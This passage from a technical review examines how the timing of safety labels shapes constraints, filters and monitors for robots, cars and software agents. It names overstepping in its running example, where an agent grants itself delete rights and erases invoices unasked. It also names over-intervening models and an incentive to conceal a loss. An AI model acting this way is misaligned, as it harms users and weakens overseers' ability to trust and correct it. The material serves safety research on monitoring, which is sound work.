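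### Leaving steps without an outcome

A takeover also makes the outcome of the run harder to interpret, because the robot and the supervisor both contributed to it. If every step gets the run's outcome as its label, the mistakes that made the takeover necessary are labelled "success" when the run succeeds, and the supervisor's corrections are labelled "failure" when it fails.

In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the outcome label only to the steps the robot takes after the last takeover. The robot's earlier steps and the supervisor's steps get no outcome label, though the robot still learns by copying the supervisor. In runs without a takeover, every step gets the label. With this rule and several other changes, a two-armed robot's success rate rose from 36% to 92% at putting a marker in a pouch and closing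 it, from 44% to 88% at putting a bottle in a paper bag, and from 12% to 38% at packing snacks. Fang and colleagues did not test the rule separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

The rule prevents undeserved praise but leaves the original mistake unlabelled. It also assumes that the supervisor repairs any earlier damage before handing back control. If the robot tore the paper bag before the takeover and the bottle later falls through the hole, the failure label goes to steps that had nothing to do with the tear.

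Teegavarapu and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they gave the robot a bonus for taking actions like the supervisor's. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a bonus raises the estimated value of the steps that led to it, including the mistakes that caused the takeover. They prevented this by keeping two sets of estimates and using only the set without the bonus to value earlier steps. Without this separation, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

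### Danger, incompetence or impatience

A supervisor may take over because somebody is about to get hurt, because the agent is doing the job badly, or because it is too slow. The record looks the same in all three cases. Even the ratings that Zhu and colleagues collected do not separate these reasons, since level 2 covers both a crash within ten steps and a substantial slowdown.

A constraint learned from takeovers reflects this mixture. If a car waits at a junction for a safe gap in the traffic and an impatient supervisor takes over and pulls out, RLIF penalises waiting. In the invoice example, suppose the agent stops at step 5 to ask for confirmation, but the user is tired of such questions and deletes the folder by hand. RLIF then penalises the request for confirmation, even though that step would have prevented the harm. Careful behaviour is often slow, so takeovers from impatience can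 lead a safety constraint to penalise it.

The absence of a takeover is ambiguous too. The supervisor may have approved of what the agent was doing, been distracted, or trusted it to recover. Zhu and colleagues think expert intervention learning did so badly on the highway because it treated states without a takeover as good, including some dangerous ones that the supervisor had not reacted to yet.

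Developers could ask the supervisor for a reason as well as a rating, with "danger", "doing it wrong" and "too slow" as separate answers. They could then learn the safety constraint from takeovers marked "danger" and use the others to improve the agent's skill and speed. This would keep a supervisor's impatience from counting as evidence of danger, but it would not show which step was to blame.

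## What late, early and spread labels do to a learned constraint

Labels on an unsafe run can be misplaced in three ways. A *late* label falls after the moment it is meant to mark, as takeovers usually do, an *early* label falls before it, and a *spread* label marks every step equally. The damage depends on how developers use the constraint learned from the labels.

### Filters and planners

A *filter* checks the agent's next proposed action and blocks it if the constraint forbids it. A *planner* chooses actions to keep the total cost of the run low, so it avoids a low-cost action that leads to a high-cost one. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on a learned cost behaves like a planner in this respect, because it learns which steps tend to lead to high-cost ones.

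Suppose the annotators of the missing-invoices run base the label on when the loss was discovered. Staff noticed it the next morning, and the agent's last action before then was to report success at step 7, so the annotators label that step. A filter trained on this label will block reports of success, which is too late to prevent the loss because both copies of the invoices are already gone.

A planner can carry the cost back to earlier steps, though the cost shrinks on the way if the planner discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 1 counts as

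$$0.9^{4}\approx 0.66 \text{ four steps earlier, and } 0.9^{20}\approx 0.12 \text{ twenty steps earlier.}$$

Step 3, where the agent gives itself delete rights, comes four steps before the report. If taking those rights always led to the cost at the report, its discounted cost would be 0.66 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent spent sixteen more steps on other chores before the report, that would fall to 0.12. A rule that blocks any action with a discounted cost above 0.5 would block an action that is certain to cause harm only if the harm is at most 6 steps away with a factor of 0.9, or 68 steps away with a factor of 0.99.

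Penalizing the agent when the loss is discovered also gives it an incentive to make the loss harder to notice, since it can then avoid the penalty without saving any invoices. No discount factor can remove that incentive, but it doesn't arise if the penalty is on the loss itself.

### Carrying a late label back

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how much a planner can infer from late labels. In its simulation, a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm may push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. A classifier learned to recognise a fallen block from camera images. The method combines this classifier with a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action, to compute the states from which the robot could no longer keep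 the red blocks standing.

In one run of 28 steps, the classifier flagged only step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The computed set began at step 14, when the blocks started to tip, even though nobody had labelled that step.

They then used the computed set to override the robot's actions and compared this with a filter based on the discounted risk of a violation. Each row of the table covers 50 trials.

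| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Discounted risk, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Discounted risk, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Computed unsafe set | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The gap between 20% and 28% is only four trials. More interestingly, halving the limit on discounted risk made the robot useless without making it much safer, so it can be hard to set a workable limit on a risk estimate carried back from a late label.

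The method also worked on a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues marked only visible spills when they labelled the images by hand, and the filter still cut spills by 63.6% when it supervised a badly trained robot.

These effects depend on the world model. When the world model for a simulated car was trained on data without any right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided the collision. A late label combined with an incomplete model can therefore have the same effect as an early label.

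### When stopping is not enough

A filter trained on late labels can still work if stopping the agent is enough to prevent the harm, as it is at step 6 of the invoice run. It may not work for a car travelling towards an obstacle, because the car keeps moving while the filter blocks its commands.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested this on language models that steered a simulated car between obstacles. They trained one monitor on whether the very next state would be a collision or off the road. Combined with a rule to stop when it detected danger, this monitor had the lowest failure rate of all the methods. But stopping ended the simulation, an option a real car doesn't have, and the car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor.

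They then gave the same monitor a recovery policy that could take over the steering. This policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove from the start, close to their best method's 85.2%. It hardly helped as a backup, because the monitor switched to it when a collision was already unavoidable. A monitor that learned from later outcomes, paired with its own recovery policy, intervened earlier and reached the goal most often. This monitor still overestimated safety, flagging only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy would fail.

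A label placed at the last moment when stopping would still help is too late for a system that has to steer to safety instead. The label has to come while whichever controller takes over can still avoid the danger.

### What safe demonstrations teach

In the block experiment, step 28 corresponds to the failure set and step 14 to its backward reachable tube. Qadri and colleagues asked which of the two a system learns from *demonstrations*, recordings of experts doing a task safely. The technique, inverse constraint learning, assumes that experts maximise a known reward while obeying an unknown constraint, and infers the constraint from the rewarding things they could have done but never did.

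They first prove that avoiding either set leads to the same behaviour. Let *P*(π) measure how well a policy π does the task. Then the problems

$$\max_{\pi}P(\pi)\ \text{ while never entering }\mathcal F
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\max_{\pi}P(\pi)\ \text{ while never entering }\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$$

have the same solutions, where $\mathcal F$ is the failure set and $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$ its tube. A policy that never fails cannot enter the tube, because it would then go on to fail. And a policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure, because the tube includes the failure set. An expert who cares only about not hitting trees therefore drives exactly like one who also refuses to get too close to stop, and no number of safe demonstrations can tell them apart.

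The proof treats failure from inside the tube as certain. As in the example of the wet and dry roads, this is true only under worst-case disturbances. An expert who can see that the road is dry might drive safely inside the tube.

Their main theorem says which of the two sets the method recovers. The learner first trains a policy with no constraint at all, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states that this policy visits from those that the expert visits. An ideal classifier gives each state *s* the score

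$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where each ρ is how often that policy visits the state. Suppose the unconstrained learner spends half its time with room to stop, 30% too close to stop and 20% in a crash, while the expert always has room to stop. The first kind of state scores log 0.5, or about −0.7. The other two score infinity, because the expert is never there. The learned constraint forbids both, and so it is the tube.

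This requires the expert to visit every safe state at least occasionally, because a safe state that no expert visited would also score infinity. Demonstrations of many different tasks reduce this problem, since together they cover more of the safe states.

To test the theory without ideal conditions, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that drove around a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed them off course. The more agile car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. Each learner received about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a numerical solver computed from the true obstacle, and the less agile car's constraint was larger. Errors occurred mainly where there were few demonstrations. For the more agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle itself, which may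 explain why earlier researchers believed they were recovering the failure set.

Because the tube depends on how a system moves, a constraint learned on one system may not suit another. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and one needs 40 metres to stop while the other needs 25. If the more agile car inherits the other's constraint, it will stay 15 metres further from the wall than it has to. Qadri and colleagues also expect too much caution when a clumsy car inherits the constraint of a moderately agile one, but that doesn't follow from their definitions. To stay out of the inherited zone, a planner for the clumsy car must begin braking at 40 metres, which is where it would have to begin anyway. A filter that only checks whether the car has entered the inherited zone will react at 25 metres, too late for this car to stop before the wall.

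### What the theorem implies for labels

The theorem is about demonstrations, which contain no violations, but labels can identify violations. If an annotator marks a crash as unsafe and the second before it, when the crash was already unavoidable, as not yet unsafe, the labels describe the failure set, whereas marking both as unsafe describes the tube.

The result about equal behaviour is still useful, because it concerns policies and not where the constraint came from. If a planner has an accurate model of the world, tolerates no violations and doesn't discount, labels at the harm and labels at the point of no return should lead to the same behaviour. Real planners meet none of these conditions perfectly, so the result is a reason not to worry too much about late labels for planners, but not a guarantee. It doesn't give the same reassurance about late labels for filters.

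Transfer also depends on what the label describes. Suppose a filter for the invoice agent learned to forbid emptying the backup store. If the company later stops making backups, deleting the folder becomes irreversible, but the filter will allow it. A constraint against leaving the company with no copy of its invoices would still apply. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on how the system moves, but they have not tested this.

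### Early labels

Suppose the invoice agent gives itself delete rights in 200 runs, and 10 of those runs end in lost files. If an annotator labels this step unsafe and a filter forbids it, the filter prevents the 10 losses but also blocks 190 harmless runs. The filter is worthwhile only if one loss is more than 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless run.

An early label can also have too little effect. If annotators mark the step unsafe in the 10 harmful runs and safe in the other 190, a classifier learns that it is unsafe 5% of the time. That estimate is accurate, and a planner could use it as a small penalty. But a method that forbids only steps with a score above one half, as Chirra and colleagues' does, will allow the step. So the constraint learned from the same early label can forbid too much or nothing at all, depending on whether the harmless runs are in the data.

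*DreamGuard* tries a compromise. Its monitor learns one label that marks only the first hazardous action, and another that fades with distance before it. A step that comes *k* steps before the hazard gets the label

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{k-1}{\rho}\Big)$$

up to a maximum distance, where ρ controls how fast the label fades. With the hazard at step 5 of the invoice run and ρ set to 2, step 2 gets 0.37, step 3 gets 0.61 and step 4 gets 1. The harmless compression of old logs thus receives the strongest early label, simply because it comes just before the deletion.

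This does less damage than it could, because only the unfaded label can make the monitor block an action. The fading label describes how close the danger is and adds to a running estimate of risk, which can put the agent on hold. It shouldn't be used as the cost of compressing logs. The complete system intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. In a live test, it kept 90.38% of the agent's usefulness with a safety rate of 72.92%.

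### Spread labels

In the earlier example of 100 labelled runs, compressing logs scored 0.30 and deleting a folder without asking scored 0.93, so a cut-off of 0.5 classified log compression as safe. A planner that uses the scores directly as penalties will treat three log compressions as roughly equal to one unconfirmed deletion. If it has to reduce its total penalty, it may stop compressing logs.

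Any step that occurs equally often in safe and unsafe runs gets a score of 0.30 here, so every step adds to the run's total. Seven neutral steps add up to 2.1. With a budget of 2, a harmless run of that length would break the constraint, and the agent would learn to do less work. It might even skip looking inside the folder to keep its total down, unless the data contained enough runs in which looking had prevented a loss.

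Learning a separate factor for each step, as Low and colleagues do, can reduce the problem. Another remedy is to construct the data so that harmless steps cannot be blamed. Zheng and colleagues generate an unsafe run around a chosen risky action, then go back to just before that action and generate safe continuations, including one in which the agent refuses. The safe and unsafe versions share every step before the branch, so only what happens afterwards can explain the different labels. In the invoice example, log compression would appear in every version, but the unconfirmed deletion would appear only in the unsafe one.

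### Training a monitor on the moment

Gu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about how the placement of blame affects a monitor. They trained a monitor on the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step. It reads a recorded run one action at a time and answers "continue", "ask" or "stop". The table shows the reward for each answer and where each stage falls in the invoice run.

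| Stage | Invoice steps | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 1, 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | 3, 4 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, with harm still preventable later | 5 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | none | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training leaves out everything after the last preventable step. In a harmless run, "continue" is right throughout.

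Besides a reward table, training the monitor requires a rule for which of its answers get the credit. If the monitor correctly answers "continue" at step 1 but fails to stop the agent at step 6, a single score for the whole run lowers the credit for both answers. Gu and colleagues instead sample several answers at the same prefix and compare them only with each other, so the monitor's answer at step 6 doesn't affect the credit for its answers at step 5. Suppose that, at step 5, two of eight answers are "stop", one is "ask" and five are "continue". Each answer's credit is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven, which gives +1.57 for "stop", +0.43 for "ask" and −0.71 for "continue".

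They trained four otherwise similar monitors with different ways of assigning credit.

| Credit for an answer | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Harmless runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole run | 31.5% | 73.4% |
| A score per step, compared with answers at all other steps | 34.8% | 74.3% |
| Compared at the same point, but scored by what followed | 38.3% | 79.7% |
| Compared at the same prefix, scored at its own step | 26.4% | 70.1% |

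Scoring single steps alone let more unsafe runs through than giving the whole run one score, perhaps because routine steps, which need no intervention, dominated the comparison. Comparing answers at the same prefix caught the most unsafe runs. It would stop 51 more out of 1,000 unsafe runs in time than whole-run credit would, but it would also interrupt 33 more out of 1,000 harmless ones. A measure that weighs missed violations and false alarms equally rose only from 39.6 to 41.2, so most of the change came from intervening more often, with a small improvement in telling safe runs from unsafe ones.

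The detailed stages helped less than the comparison at the same prefix. When a simpler reward treated "ask" and "stop" as equally right throughout the window for intervention, the monitor missed 27.8% of unsafe runs instead of 26.4% and left almost the same share of harmless runs alone. The stages mainly improved the monitor's timing. With them, its first "stop" fell exactly on the boundary in 30.7% of unsafe runs, compared with 26.5% under the simpler reward.

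A model trained on good labels for every step can still miss unsafe runs if nearly all the labels are the same. When Gu and colleagues trained a model only to imitate the right answer at each of 22,000 steps, 85% of the examples were labelled "continue", and the model missed 67.1% of unsafe runs. Their reinforcement learning method gives equal total weight to steps that need an intervention and steps that don't.

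The finished monitor also learned from its own false alarms. It wrote rules for when an apparent violation is harmless, and kept a rule only if it did not mark any of the known violations used to test it as harmless. The monitor missed 27.6% of unsafe runs and left 80.0% of harmless ones alone, so learning when not to intervene restored most of the usefulness lost in the earlier training.

### How far to trust those labels

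A model annotator placed the moments in the test runs as well as the training labels. The test moments determine whether an intervention counts as in time. The second model checked for hindsight, and an automatic check confirmed that all the evidence quoted in the training labels was in the record. Neither check shows that people would choose the same steps.

Gu and colleagues offer a further test of whether the annotator placed the last preventable steps too early. If so, monitors would often flag an unsafe run correctly but seemingly too late. For 12 of 14 monitors, the share of unsafe runs flagged in time was within 2.3 percentage points of the share flagged at any time, which is some evidence that the labels are not too early. The test cannot detect labels that are too late, because those make late interventions look timely.

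The signal is the weakest of the three moments. Gu and colleagues don't use it to score timing because they consider the point at which evidence becomes sufficient to be subjective. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) supports their caution. Three trained annotators using the same written criteria agreed on when to intervene only slightly more often than expected by chance. The study recommends keeping the spread of several annotators' answers as the label instead of choosing one right step.

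Models may also lean towards early labels. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models watched a student solve brain teasers and decided when to help. Most intervened very often, and typically only about 18% of the way through the student's reasoning, while people waited longer. The models interrupted even when the student would have found the answer alone. If model annotators place the signal as early, a monitor that learns from them will ask too many questions.

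### When stepping in helps

A monitor can be right that a run will fail and still make things worse by intervening. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when to step in. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that an intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

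$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d,\qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad p>p^*=\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a trial with 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes, so *p*\* was about 82%. The failure rate was above *p*\*, so the formula predicted a gain, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best method raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On question-answering tasks, where agents failed much less often, no intervention produced a gain, and one agent's success rate fell from 64% to below 39%.

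Interventions by the monitor lowered the agent's success rate from 57% to 51%, even though the monitor ranked steps from failed runs as riskier than steps from successful ones 94% of the time. It had learned from spread labels, with every step labelled by the outcome of its run. Nearly all the damage came from interventions at the agent's first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. A likely explanation is that the monitor had partly learned which tasks were hard, and a task's difficulty is no reason to undo a good first step. Vasudev and colleagues could not test this explanation because they did not train a monitor on labels for single steps. They found that intervening at random, equally often, was about as harmful, with a success rate of 49%.

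Their condition counts a ruined success as being as bad as a failure. For harm, it needs a weight. If one harm is as bad as *H* spoiled harmless runs, the threshold becomes

$$p^*=\frac{d}{H\,r+d}.$$

With the household figures and *H* = 20, *p*\* falls from 82% to 19%. The same formula applies to the delete rights, which led to harm in 5% of runs. Blocking them prevents every harm but spoils every harmless run, so *r* and *d* are both 1 and blocking is worthwhile only if *H* is above 19. Suppose that asking the user for confirmation instead prevents 90% of the harms and spoils 2% of the harmless runs. Then *p*\* is about 2% even with *H* = 1, so asking is worthwhile. An early label can therefore justify asking for confirmation even when it doesn't justify blocking.

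### Which moment suits which use

The table matches each use with the moment that seems to serve it best. Much of the table is inference, because nobody has compared all these labels on the same runs.

| Use | Where to put the label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that only has to stop the agent | The boundary, or at the latest the last preventable step | Inference, consistent with Gu and colleagues' results |
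| A filter that has to steer out of danger | Before the point of no return for the controller that takes over | Pandya and colleagues' driving simulation |
| A monitor that can ask questions | The signal, with several annotators' answers | Gu and colleagues tested the signal with the other two moments; using several annotators is a proposal |
| A planner with a good model of what follows | The harm itself | Nakamura and colleagues' robots; inference for software agents |
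| A planner with a poor model, or with harm that appears much later | The boundary | Inference from discounting and from the failures of incomplete models |
| Training the agent out of a bad habit | The origin, with examples of the right decision at the same point | Inference |

A developer may need more than one of these labels from the same run. In the invoice case, a filter would use the unconfirmed deletion at step 5, a planner would use the permanent loss after step 6, and a lesson about checking old notes would use the mistake at step 2.
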